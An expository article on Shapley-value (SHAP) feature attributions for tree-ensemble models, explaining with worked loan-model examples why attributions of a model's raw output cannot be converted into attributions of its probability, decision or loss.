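# Explaining a model's loss with Shapley values, and other non-linear transforms of its output

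## What Shapley attributions, model outputs and losses are

A Shapley attribution splits a number that a machine-learning model produces among the model's input features. Each feature's share can be positive, negative or zero, and the shares add up to the difference between the number and a baseline. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in game theory in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. Štrumbelj and Kononenko later used it to explain single classifications, and in 2017 Lundberg and Lee gave it the name most people now know it by, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) (Sarpong and Commey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). Analysts often apply it to models made of decision trees, in fields including finance, medicine, ecology and law enforcement (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, 2026).

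Analysts usually split the model's raw output, the number it produces before any further calculation. But they often want to explain a probability, a decision, or the size of the model's error on a case whose true outcome is now known.

### From features to a loss

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. Each input follows one path of tests down to a leaf, and the leaf holds a number. A boosted ensemble contains many such trees, which the training procedure adds one after another, and its raw output is the sum of their numbers:

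$$f(x) = f_1(x) + f_2(x) + \dots + f_K(x)$$

Chen and Guestrin set out this additive form in *XGBoost* (2016), the paper behind the widely used software library of that name. Users of the library typically cap K at several hundred to a few thousand trees, according to *What Functions Does XGBoost Learn?* (2026). For *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues trained a kidney-disease classifier with 333 features and 2,300 trees, each at most five tests deep.

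When the model is a classifier with two possible outcomes, the raw output (also called the margin) is usually a log-odds: the natural logarithm of the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of its absence. The logistic function turns it into a probability p:

$$p = \sigma(f) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

A raw output of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half. The probability approaches 1 for large positive outputs and 0 for large negative outputs.

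A loss is a number for how wrong a prediction is, and calculating it takes one more ingredient, the label y, which is the true outcome. For a classifier y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the usual choice is the log loss:

$$\text{log loss} = -\,[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,]$$

In terms of the raw output f, the log loss is $\ln(1+e^{-f})$ when y = 1 and $\ln(1+e^{f})$ when y = 0. Models that predict a quantity, such as a duration in minutes, more often use the squared error, $(y - f)^2$. A classifier can also use the squared error, with the predicted probability p in place of f.

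For example, a toy loan model predicts whether a borrower will default from two features: whether the borrower missed a payment in the past year, and whether the borrower's debt is high. One of its two trees adds 1 to the raw output if the borrower missed a payment and subtracts 1 otherwise. The other adds 1 if the borrower both missed a payment and has high debt, and adds 0 otherwise. The table gives the results for all four kinds of borrower.

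| Missed payment | Debt | Raw output | Probability of default | Log loss if the borrower defaults | Log loss if the borrower repays | Squared error of p if the borrower defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | high | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.014 |
| yes | low | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.072 |
| no | high | −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.313 | 0.534 |
| no | low | −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.313 | 0.534 |

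The raw output and the probability depend only on the features, but the loss also depends on the label. A predicted probability of 0.881 gives a low loss if the borrower defaults and a high loss if the borrower repays.

### Coalitions, value functions and the Shapley value

Shapley attributions take their terms from game theory. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come to work. A coalition is any subset S of the employees. The value function v, also called the game, gives the profit v(S) for each coalition. The problem is how to pay each employee fairly for the profit they produced together.

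In a model the features take the place of the employees, and a coalition is a set of features whose actual values count as known. If N is the set of all d features, v(N) is the value with everything known and v(∅) the value with nothing known. The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S is the change in value when i joins, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. This change can depend on who is there already, and when it does, the features interact. The Shapley value deals with that by averaging over every order in which the features could arrive:

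$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction in front is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, it is always 1/2. With three, it is 1/3 when i comes first or last. When i comes second, S contains one of the other two features, and the fraction is 1/6 for each choice.

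Before anyone can apply the formula to the loan model, v needs a definition, because the trees cannot run on half a borrower. The simplest way out is to pick a reference sample, a second data point whose values stand in for the features outside the coalition. Take the borrower with a missed payment and high debt as the case to explain, and a borrower with no missed payment and low debt as the reference. Then:

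- v(∅) = −1, the raw output for the reference borrower
- v({missed payment}) = 1, with the debt still at the reference's low value
- v({debt}) = −1, because high debt changes nothing without a missed payment
- v({missed payment, debt}) = 2, the raw output for the borrower in question

If the missed payment is added first, it raises the value from −1 to 1, a contribution of 2. If it is added after the debt, it raises the value from −1 to 2, a contribution of 3. Its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. The debt contributes 0 when it is added first and 1 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The extra point for having both features is an interaction, and Shapley values split it equally between the two features.

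### The sum property and linearity

The two attributions add up to 3, which is the distance from −1 to 2. This always happens:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$$

Shapley values sum to v(N) − v(∅) because the contributions in any single order are successive changes from v(∅) to v(N), and averaging over orders preserves their sum. The literature calls this sum property efficiency, completeness or local accuracy.

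Linearity concerns what happens when one game is a combination of others. For any two games v and w over the same features and any constants α and β,

$$\phi_i(\alpha v + \beta w) = \alpha\,\phi_i(v) + \beta\,\phi_i(w)$$

This follows from the formula, since the weights depend only on the sizes of the coalitions and not on v. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) compares it to employment, where someone who works for two companies should receive the sum of the two salaries, and neither salary should depend on performance at the other company. Shapley proved that only one rule has both of these properties and gives equal shares to interchangeable players and nothing to players who never make a difference.

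These guarantees hold for any game the analyst chooses. Chen and colleagues point out that the game can represent a model's prediction for one sample, its loss on that sample, or its loss over a whole dataset. If v comes from the raw output, the Shapley values are output attributions, like the 2.5 and 0.5 above. If v comes from the loss, they are loss attributions, and a negative one means that knowing the feature lowers the loss. The sum property holds in both cases, but output attributions sum to a change in output, while loss attributions sum to a change in loss.

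### Filling in missing features from reference samples

Attributions computed with a single reference sample compare two specific samples. In the loan example, they explain why this borrower looks riskier than one particular other borrower. A different reference can change the attributions. If the reference borrower also missed a payment but has low debt, the raw output rises only from 1 to 2, and the attributions are 0 for the missed payment and 1 for the debt.

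Analysts therefore usually take many reference samples, which together form the background data. For each coalition they keep the known features at their actual values, copy the remaining features from each reference sample in turn, run the model, and average the results. With R reference samples $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(R)}$, the value function is

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} f\big(x_S,\; z^{(r)}_{\bar S}\big)$$

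where $x_S$ holds the known features and $z^{(r)}_{\bar S}$ the borrowed ones. Shapley values of this game are interventional attributions (Chen and colleagues prefer the name "marginal"). The game is an average of R single-reference games, so by linearity the interventional attribution of a feature is the average of its R single-reference attributions. With the two reference borrowers above, the missed payment gets (2.5 + 0)/2 = 1.25 and the debt gets (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. They sum to 2, the distance from the average reference output of 0 to the borrower's 2.

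Copying values in this way ignores any correlation between the known and missing features, so it can produce combinations that no real person has. The main alternative is to average only over values that are plausible given the known ones, which gives conditional attributions. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that did not use body mass index, but conditional attributions still gave that feature high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. The interventional version is better for finding out what a model does with its inputs.

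### Why trees make the calculation feasible

The formula sums over every coalition, and each added feature doubles the number of coalitions. The kidney model's 333 features form about 10<sup>100</sup> coalitions. Sampling coalitions is possible for any kind of model, but Lundberg and colleagues estimated that computing precise attributions this way for their kidney dataset would have taken almost two days of processor time.

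For trees there is a way round this, and linearity opens it. The raw output is a sum of trees, so the game for the ensemble is the sum of the games for the single trees, and

$$\phi_i(f_1 + \dots + f_K) = \phi_i(f_1) + \dots + \phi_i(f_K)$$

In the loan model, the first tree's attributions are 2 for the missed payment and 0 for the debt, measured against the borrower with no missed payment and low debt. The second tree's are 0.5 for each. Adding these gives 2.5 for the missed payment and 0.5 for the debt, as before.

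Laberge and Pequignot apply linearity a second time, writing each tree as a sum over its paths from root to leaf. A feature that isn't tested on a path cannot affect that path's contribution, so it can be ignored for that path. A path with five tests therefore involves at most five features and 32 coalitions, however many features the dataset has. TreeSHAP, the family of algorithms that Lundberg and colleagues developed from this structure, avoids listing even those coalitions. Its running time grows with the number and size of the trees rather than exponentially with the number of features. A newer method by Wettenstein and colleagues, now part of XGBoost's code, ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the older algorithm on a set of XGBoost models.

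All of this depends on the explained quantity being a sum over trees, as the raw output is. The probability and the loss are not such sums, because the logistic function and the logarithm act on the total of the trees' outputs.

### The two variants of TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP has two variants, which treat missing features differently. Interventional TreeSHAP fills them from reference samples, as above, and computes the attributions exactly. Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background data. When it reaches a test on a missing feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the number of training samples that went down it, which the tree stores. It is meant to estimate conditional attributions, but Chen and colleagues class its estimates as biased. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) traces the deeper difference between the variants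 to their games. The interventional game depends only on the model's output for each input, while the path-dependent game also depends on the structure of the trained trees. The two games coincide if the features are independent.

Suppose 50 of 100 training borrowers missed a payment, and 40 of those 50 have high debt, compared with 10 of the other 50. Suppose also that the loan model's second tree tests for the missed payment first. When only the missed payment is known, the tree's path-dependent value is 40/50 = 0.8, because it averages over only the training borrowers who reached the debt test. The interventional value, with all 100 borrowers as background data, is 50/100 = 0.5. Rebuilding the tree with the debt test at the top gives the same output for every borrower, but the training counts are then on different branches.

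| Method | Missed payment | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, missed payment tested first | 1.45 | 0.15 | 1.6 |
| Path-dependent, debt tested first | 1.15 | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| Interventional, either tree | 1.30 | 0.30 | 1.6 |

Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge this inconsistency between equivalent trees but report that the path-dependent variant is more widely used because it needs little computation. The interventional variant's running time grows in proportion to the number of background samples. The documentation of SHAP, the best-known software package for these attributions, suggests using 100 to 1,000. SHAP can explain probabilities and losses only with the interventional variant.

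### Where linearity stops

Shapley values are linear in the output being explained, so doubling the raw output doubles every attribution. Adding a constant to the output changes none of them, because the constant cancels in every marginal contribution. The logistic function is nonlinear. Moving the raw output from 1 to 2 raises the probability by 0.15, but moving it from 2 to 3 raises it by only 0.07. The effect of a change in the raw output on the probability therefore depends on the starting value, and the same is true for log loss and squared error.

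Adding the baseline to the output attributions and applying the logistic function to the sum still gives the model's exact probability, as described in SHAP's documentation, but it doesn't divide that probability among the features. Lundberg and colleagues faced this problem in 2019, when they wanted to split a model's loss among its features to monitor a hospital's predictions over time. They wrote that "there is no simple way to adjust the Shapley values of a function" to account exactly for a non-linear transform of its output, so they used an approximation that handles one reference sample at a time.

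## Why output attributions cannot be converted into loss attributions

An analyst who has output attributions for a prediction and then learns the true outcome generally cannot compute the loss attributions from them without running the model again. The loss is a fixed function of the output and the label, but a non-linear transform creates interactions between features that do not interact in the raw output. When features do interact in the raw output, their output attributions do not contain enough information to determine the loss attributions.

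### What linearity covers

Let v be the raw-output game with a single reference sample, and let g be the transform, for example the squared error for a known label. The transformed game gives each coalition the number g(v(S)), and the Shapley value of feature i in that game is

$$\phi_i(g \circ v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_S\,\big[g(v(S \cup \{i\})) - g(v(S))\big]$$

where $w_S$ is the same share of orders as in the ordinary formula. If g is linear plus a constant, $g(t) = \alpha t + \beta$, every attribution is α times the output attribution, as when an analyst converts a predicted duration from hours to minutes.

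For any other g, the bracket depends on where the output starts as well as on how far it moves. The squared error shows how far linearity can still help:

$$(y - v(S))^2 = y^2 - 2y\,v(S) + v(S)^2$$

The first term is a constant and the second is a multiple of the output game, so linearity covers both. It does not cover the third term, which is the square of the game, because a square is not a weighted sum.

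### How a transform creates interactions

The problem arises even for the simplest models. Suppose the output is additive, so that each feature j adds a fixed amount $a_j$ to a baseline c, whichever other features are known:

$$v(S) = c + \sum_{j \in S} a_j$$

Feature i makes the same marginal contribution, $a_i$, in every order, so its output attribution is $a_i$. In the transformed game, its marginal contribution is $g(t + a_i) - g(t)$, where t is the output before i joins. Both t and this contribution depend on which features joined before i.

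To measure the interaction between features i and j, take the effect of adding both and subtract the effects of adding each alone:

$$I_{ij} = g(c + a_i + a_j) - g(c + a_i) - g(c + a_j) + g(c)$$

Near c, the transform is approximately $g(c + t) \approx g(c) + g'(c)\,t + \tfrac{1}{2} g''(c)\,t^2$. Substituting this into all four terms cancels the constants and the first-order parts, which leaves

$$I_{ij} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} g''(c)\,\big[(a_i + a_j)^2 - a_i^2 - a_j^2\big] = g''(c)\,a_i a_j$$

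The interaction is therefore large when the transform curves sharply and both features have large effects on the output. For the usual transforms the derivatives are:

| Transform of the raw output f | First derivative | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, p | p(1 − p) | p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) |
| Log loss | p − y | p(1 − p) |
| Squared error | 2(f − y) | 2 |

The second derivative of the probability with respect to the log-odds is positive when the probability is below one half and negative when it is above. Two features that both raise the log-odds therefore increase a low probability by more than the sum of their separate effects, and a high probability by less. For the two losses, the second derivative is never negative and doesn't depend on the label.

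Statisticians know this effect from regression. Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, derived the same term for models that predict a probability. When the model has no interaction term, the interaction on the probability scale is the product of the two coefficients and the second derivative. This is easy to overlook. In a review they cite of 13 economics journals, none of the 72 articles that used interaction terms in non-linear models between 1980 and 2000 interpreted the coefficient correctly. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), on a statistical model of social networks, calls these interactions "mechanical" to distinguish them from those a modeller adds deliberately.

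A suitable transform can also remove interactions. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction removable if some transform of the outcome makes the effects additive. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated data points, in which y is the exponential of the sum of two features and noise. The interaction between the features is significant in a regression on y but not in a regression on the logarithm of y.

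*Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) builds an attribution method on this idea. The method searches for an increasing transform that makes the coalition values as close to additive as possible, while estimating the features' contributions. These contributions add up on the transformed scale, but dividing up a loss requires shares that add up to the change in that loss.

### A worked example

Take a model with two features, A and B, and an additive output. The baseline output is 0, A adds 3 and B subtracts 1, so the prediction is 2. The table gives the squared error of each coalition for two possible labels.

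| Known features | Raw output | Squared error if the label is 2 | Squared error if the label is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| A | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| B | −1 | 9 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 0 | 9 |

With label 2, A lowers the loss by 3 if it comes first (from 4 to 1) and by 9 if it comes second (from 9 to 0). Its loss attribution is the average, −6. B raises the loss by 5 if it comes first and lowers it by 1 if it comes second, so its loss attribution is +2. With label −1 the same calculation gives +12 for A and −4 for B.

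| | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output attribution | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Loss attribution, label 2 | −6 | +2 | −4 |
| Loss attribution, label −1 | +12 | −4 | +8 |

The same output attributions go with opposite loss attributions when the label is 2 and when it is −1. Feature A raises the output, which moves it closer to 2 but further from −1. So we can't tell from a large positive output attribution whether the feature helped or hurt the prediction unless we know the label.

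The label's own influence is simple, however. In the expansion of the squared error, the label multiplies only the output itself. Raising the label by 3, from −1 to 2, therefore changes each loss attribution by −6 times the output attribution: −18 for A, which takes it from +12 to −6, and +6 for B, which takes it from −4 to +2. The log loss has the same structure, because it equals $\ln(1 + e^{f}) - y f$. The loss attribution for label 1 is always the loss attribution for label 0 minus the output attribution. The loan model, with the borrower who missed a payment and has high debt compared to one with neither, shows this:

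| | Missed payment | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Output attribution | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss attribution if the borrower repays | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| Loss attribution if the borrower defaults | −1.09 | −0.09 |

An analyst who has the loss attributions for one label can therefore get those for the other by subtraction, but the first set must be calculated separately. For the output, the missed payment's attribution is five times the debt's. For the loss, it is about three and a half times the debt's if the borrower repays and about twelve times if the borrower defaults.

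### Two shortcuts that fail

The obvious way to convert an output attribution can get even the direction of the total change in loss wrong. It adds the attribution to the baseline output, computes the loss there, and subtracts the baseline loss. With label 2, A moves the output from 0 to 3 and the loss from 4 to 1, which gives −3. B moves the output from 0 to −1 and the loss from 4 to 9, which gives +5. These sum to +2, but the loss actually changes by −4, from 4 to 0.

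The missing −6 is the interaction. The formula $g'' a_i a_j$ gives it exactly, as 2 × 3 × (−1) = −6, because the squared error has no terms beyond second order. The Shapley value splits the −6 equally, which turns −3 into −6 and +5 into +2.

Multiplying each output attribution by the slope of the loss doesn't give correct loss attributions either. With label 2, the prediction is exactly right, so the slope at the prediction is 0 and both features get 0, although the loss has fallen by 4. The slope at the baseline is −4, which gives −12 and +4. These have the right signs but sum to −8, twice the actual change.

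### Two models with the same output attributions

When the output is additive and the loss is squared error, an exact formula converts output attributions into loss attributions, but it also needs the label and the baseline. The formula fails when the output has interactions. In a second model, for example, A alone raises the output from 0 to 4, B alone leaves it at 0, and both together give 2.

| Known features | Additive model: output | Additive model: loss, label 2 | Second model: output | Second model: loss, label 2 |
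|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | −1 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| A and B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the second model, A contributes 4 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its output attribution is 3. B contributes 0 or −2, so its output attribution is −1. These attributions, the baseline and the prediction are all the same as in the additive model. But in the second model neither feature changes the loss on its own, and whichever comes second lowers it by 4, so each has a loss attribution of −2. In the additive model, A's loss attribution is −6 and B's is +2, so B's has the opposite sign in the two models.

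This rules out any conversion formula that uses only the output attributions, the baseline, the prediction and the label. These are identical for the two models, so such a formula would return the same loss attributions for both and be wrong for at least one. The analyst has to compute the loss on the coalitions themselves, or accept an approximation such as the generalized rescale rule in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021). With more features or more reference samples, even a transform that always increases, such as the logistic function, can reverse the ranking of the features.

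### When conversion is exact

Multiplying every output attribution by the same constant is exact for all models only if g is linear plus a constant. Any transform that works for every model must at least leave additive models additive. That requires

$$g(c + a + b) - g(c + a) = g(c + b) - g(c)$$

for every c, a and b. In other words, a step of size b must have the same effect wherever it starts, and among continuous functions only straight lines behave like that.

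Conversion can still be exact for a particular prediction. If only one feature differs from the reference sample, that feature receives the whole change in g, whatever the shape of g. Conversion is also exact if every coalition's output falls on the same straight stretch of g. The absolute error, which is the distance between output and label, is straight on each side of the label. In the additive example with label 5, every coalition's output is below 5, so the loss attributions are −3 and +1, which are the output attributions with their signs reversed. With label 2, the outputs fall on both sides of the label, and reversing the signs no longer gives the loss attributions. With several reference samples, the outputs must fall on a straight stretch for each sample, and the slope must be the same for all of them. Checking this requires computing the coalitions' outputs, so conversion saves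 little work unless the analyst can bound the outputs in advance.

### Do attributions of a non-additive function mean anything?

A loss is non-additive even when the model is additive, so loss attributions are open to a wider criticism of Shapley values. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argued that Shapley values are hard to interpret for non-additive models. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which matches common intuition. Kumar and colleagues contrast this with a model that multiplies together independent features that each average zero. The expected output is zero until every feature is known, so only the last feature revealed changes it. Each feature is last equally often, so all of them get equal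 shares. If there are two features with the values 10 and 0.5, the output is 5 and each gets 2.5, although one value is twenty times the other.

Kumar and colleagues also question the additivity axiom, which makes Shapley values linear in the game. They note that the sum of two games has no special meaning for feature importance, and quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without it, a rule that gives equal shares to all features that make any difference would also be acceptable. Kumar and colleagues think that, for someone who wants to know which change to the data would change the prediction most, Shapley values of a non-additive model are as uninformative as equal shares would be for a linear model.

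The criticism applies directly to the squared error, because the interaction it creates, $2 a_i a_j$, is a product. In the worked example, A and B each get half of the −6 interaction, although A's effect on the output is three times as large. B's loss attribution of +2 is also an average of a 5-point rise in loss when A is absent and a 1-point fall when A is present.

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) partly answers this. It writes any function as the sum of a baseline and a component for each feature, each pair, each group of three, and so on. A feature's Shapley value is its own component plus half of each pair component it belongs to, a third of each three-way component it belongs to, and so on. For the squared error with label 2, the components are −3 for A, +5 for B and −6 for the pair. The first shortcut above computed the components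 for A and B correctly but left out the pair component.

Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values report attributions for groups of up to n features. If no interaction in the model involves more than n features, these values recover all the model's components exactly. Ordinary Shapley values are the case n = 1, so they recover a model without interactions, even if each feature's effect is a complicated curve. Bordt and von Luxburg confirmed this with an additive classifier trained on the Folktables Travel dataset. For the feature they plotted, the attributions lay almost exactly on the model's curve. They explained the classifier's decision function, which is additive. If they had explained its predicted probabilities instead, the logistic function would have added interactions.

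With n = 2, this approach fully explains the squared error of an additive model, because squaring creates interactions only between pairs of features. The explanation is longer, though, since a model with 333 features has 55,278 pairs. The log loss is harder to explain because its curve can create interactions among any number of features, and interactions among many features are difficult to estimate. In a test on artificial checkerboard functions, Bordt and von Luxburg measured a three-way interaction precisely but could only detect a seven-way one, because measuring it would have taken too many samples.

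This answers the objection about hidden interactions for people willing to read the extra terms, but the ordinary single number per feature can still hide them. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a feature can get an attribution of zero while taking part in several interactions whose effects cancel, and they do not claim that Shapley values suit every function. Choosing a better scale doesn't solve the problem either. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) fitted additive approximations to a model's outputs on one language task. The median share of variance explained was 0.333 for log-odds and 0.028 for probabilities. The two figures are not directly comparable, but in both cases most of the variance was left unexplained.

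Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), from the same group in Tübingen, are more sceptical in their later paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. They show that each feature's attribution depends on that feature alone exactly when the model is additive. In one of their examples, a heart disease model, the attribution for age rises with age among similar patients. But raising one of these patients' age while holding the other features fixed lowers the predicted risk, because the other features' attributions also change. This can happen for a loss even when the model's output is additive.

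*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test, under which an explanation is informative only if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other data points that the prediction alone would have allowed. Interventional Shapley values fail this test even for additive models if each feature's component can be a decision tree of any depth, but they pass for single decision trees of limited depth. So even where the split between features is clear, a single set of attributions may give no information about the model's behaviour on other cases unless the model's complexity is limited.

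## Choosing what to explain: raw score, probability, decision or loss

An analyst has to choose which quantity to explain before computing any attributions. Attributions of the raw score show which features raised or lowered it. Attributions of the probability show which features made the event more or less likely, and attributions of the decision show which features moved the case across the cutoff. Attributions of the loss show which features made the prediction better or worse, but computing them requires the true outcome, which a lender may learn only years after making the loan.

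The table gives all four for the loan model, comparing the borrower who missed a payment and has high debt with one who has neither problem. The lender declines anyone whose predicted probability of default is above a cutoff.

| Quantity | Units | Needs the label? | Missed payment | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | log-odds | no | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of default | probability | no | 0.54 | 0.07 |
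| Decision, cutoff 0.5 | 1 = declined | no | 1 | 0 |
| Decision, cutoff 0.8 | 1 = declined | no | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Log loss if the borrower repays | log loss | yes | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| Log loss if the borrower defaults | log loss | yes | −1.09 | −0.09 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, debt gets none of the attribution for the decision, because the missed payment alone takes the probability to 0.73. With a cutoff of 0.8, neither problem alone is enough to reach the cutoff, so each gets half of the attribution. Decision attributions therefore depend on the lender's cutoff as well as on the model.

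A clinician who weighs the risk of a disease against the risks of treating it needs probabilities. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 50% risk to 73% but a 1% risk only to 2.7%, and the clinician may act on the first change and ignore the second. An engineer who wants to know why a model's predictions have got worse needs to explain the loss. A developer who wants to see what a model has learned is usually better off with the raw output, because the logistic function adds interactions that the model may not contain.

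### Explaining a refusal of credit

An applicant who asks why a lender refused a loan is asking about a decision, but lenders' methods often explain the score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs one such method, which researchers at Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later tried to patent. The lender refuses credit when the predicted probability of default exceeds a threshold. The method explains a refusal by taking the difference in log-odds between the applicant and an approved reference profile and using Shapley values to divide it among groups of related features.

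A feature can contribute a lot to a model's score without affecting the decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) gives an example with three features, in which SHAP assigns the third the largest share of the score. The third feature changes the score only if the first or second is present, but either of those already takes the score past the cutoff, so the third never affects the decision.

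The same paper argues that attributing the decision itself doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a lender declines anyone with either of two faults, and an applicant has both. Whichever fault is added first changes the decision, so each gets an attribution of 0.5. If the lender declined only people with both faults, whichever was added second would change the decision, and each would again get 0.5. But to get the loan, the applicant would have to fix both faults under the first policy and only one under the second. The paper recommends counterfactual explanations instead, which list the sets of changes that would reverse the decision.

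Regulation B, the US rule on credit refusals, still provides a good argument for explaining the score. It entitles applicants to specific reasons for a refusal, which must relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, note that the official interpretations describe ways to select these reasons by comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants. A score attribution that uses applicants who narrowly passed as its baseline closely follows the first method.

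The result depends heavily on which passing applicants the lender compares against. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, one declined applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who narrowly passed. With the same model, revolving credit contributed most when the comparison group was passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and used 27% of their revolving credit on average.

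### How the scale changes the attributions

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, worked out exactly how attributions differ between the log-odds, the probability and the decision in a simple case. Their model has two independent, normally distributed features. They rescale the features so that both have mean 0 and coefficient 1, which makes the raw output

$$f = \beta_0 + x_1 + x_2$$

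where $\beta_0$ is the average raw output. The features have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and the decision is positive when f is at least 0.

For a coalition S, let $m_S$ be the expected raw output given the known features, and $s_S^2$ the variance that the unknown features still contribute. The three value functions are then

$$v_{\text{raw}}(S) = m_S, \qquad v_{\text{prob}}(S) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_S}{\sqrt{\lambda + s_S^2}}\right), \qquad v_{\text{dec}}(S) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_S}{s_S}\right)$$

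Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. A probit model uses Φ to turn the raw output into a probability, and its λ is 1. A logit model uses the logistic function, which Kumar and Chandran approximate with a stretched Φ, and its λ is 8/π, or about 2.55. When both features are known, no variance remains and the value of the decision is 1 or 0.

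Putting these into the Shapley formula gives the attributions of the first feature:

$$\phi_1^{\text{raw}} = x_1$$

$$\phi_1^{\text{prob}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\beta_0 + x_1}{\sqrt{\lambda + \sigma_2^2}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\beta_0}{\sqrt{\lambda + \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\beta_0 + x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\beta_0 + x_2}{\sqrt{\lambda + \sigma_1^2}}\right)\right]$$

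The formula for the decision is the same with λ = 0, except that the third Φ becomes 1 if the decision is positive and 0 if it is negative. The raw-output attribution depends only on the feature's own value, while the other two also depend on the other feature's value and on how widely both features vary.

Learning a feature's value has two effects. It shifts the expected score, and it reduces the uncertainty about the score. Only the first effect matters for the log-odds, but both matter for the probability and the decision. A feature at its mean doesn't shift the expected score, so it gets zero in log-odds, but it still reduces the uncertainty. The formulas give these attributions for a logit model with $\beta_0 = 1$, $\sigma_1 = 2$ and $\sigma_2 = 1$, when both features are exactly at their means:

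| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.071 | 0.021 | 0.092 |
| Decision | 0.239 | 0.089 | 0.327 |

The probability attributions add up to 0.092 because a case with average features has a probability of about 0.73, while the average probability over all cases is only 0.64. When the case is compared with one reference sample at a time, moving to the mean from a value below it raises the log-odds by as much as moving from an equally distant value above it lowers them. These changes cancel in log-odds but not in probability. The average score here is positive, and in that range the probability curve flattens as the score rises, so the gain from below is larger than the loss from above. If the average score is negative, as in a loan-default model where most borrowers repay, the effect is reversed and average features get negative attributions.

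This can also give a feature's attributions opposite signs on different scales. In the same example, if the first feature is slightly below its mean, at −0.1, its attribution is −0.1 in log-odds but about +0.05 in probability, because the reduction in uncertainty outweighs the small downward shift.

The most important feature can change too. Suppose $\beta_0$ is 0 and both features have the same positive value c. Their log-odds attributions are equal, but the feature that varies more gets a larger share of the probability and of the decision. Kumar and Chandran illustrate this with a bank that approves applications when the raw output is above 0. An applicant has a value of 0.1 for both features, and the second rarely moves the score by more than 0.1 in either direction. Knowing the first feature makes approval almost certain, because the second is unlikely to bring the score below 0. Knowing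 only the second leaves the decision uncertain, because the first could still change the score a lot. But the same change in either feature would move this applicant's score equally, so the first feature's larger attribution doesn't mean that the applicant would gain more by changing it.

Kumar and Chandran simulated a million cases for each of several settings to find out how often the scales disagree. The table shows the results when the average log-odds is 0. The first figure in each cell is the share of cases where the scales disagree on a sign, and the second is the share where they disagree on the top feature.

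| Standard deviations of the two features | Log-odds and probability | Probability and decision | Log-odds and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 21.6% / 6.9% | 21.6% / 7.0% |
| 2 and 1 | 6.5% / 3.5% | 17.5% / 3.4% | 21.6% / 7.0% |
| 200 and 100 | 21.3% / 7.0% | 0.3% / 0.0% | 21.6% / 7.0% |

When the scores vary little, they all fall on a nearly straight part of the probability curve, so the explanations of log-odds and probability agree. When the scores vary very widely, almost every probability is close to 0 or 1, so explaining the probability is much like explaining the decision. Realistic models are more likely to resemble the middle row. In that row, raising the average log-odds to 1 increased the disagreement between log-odds and probability to 10.7% for sign and 5.5% for the top feature.

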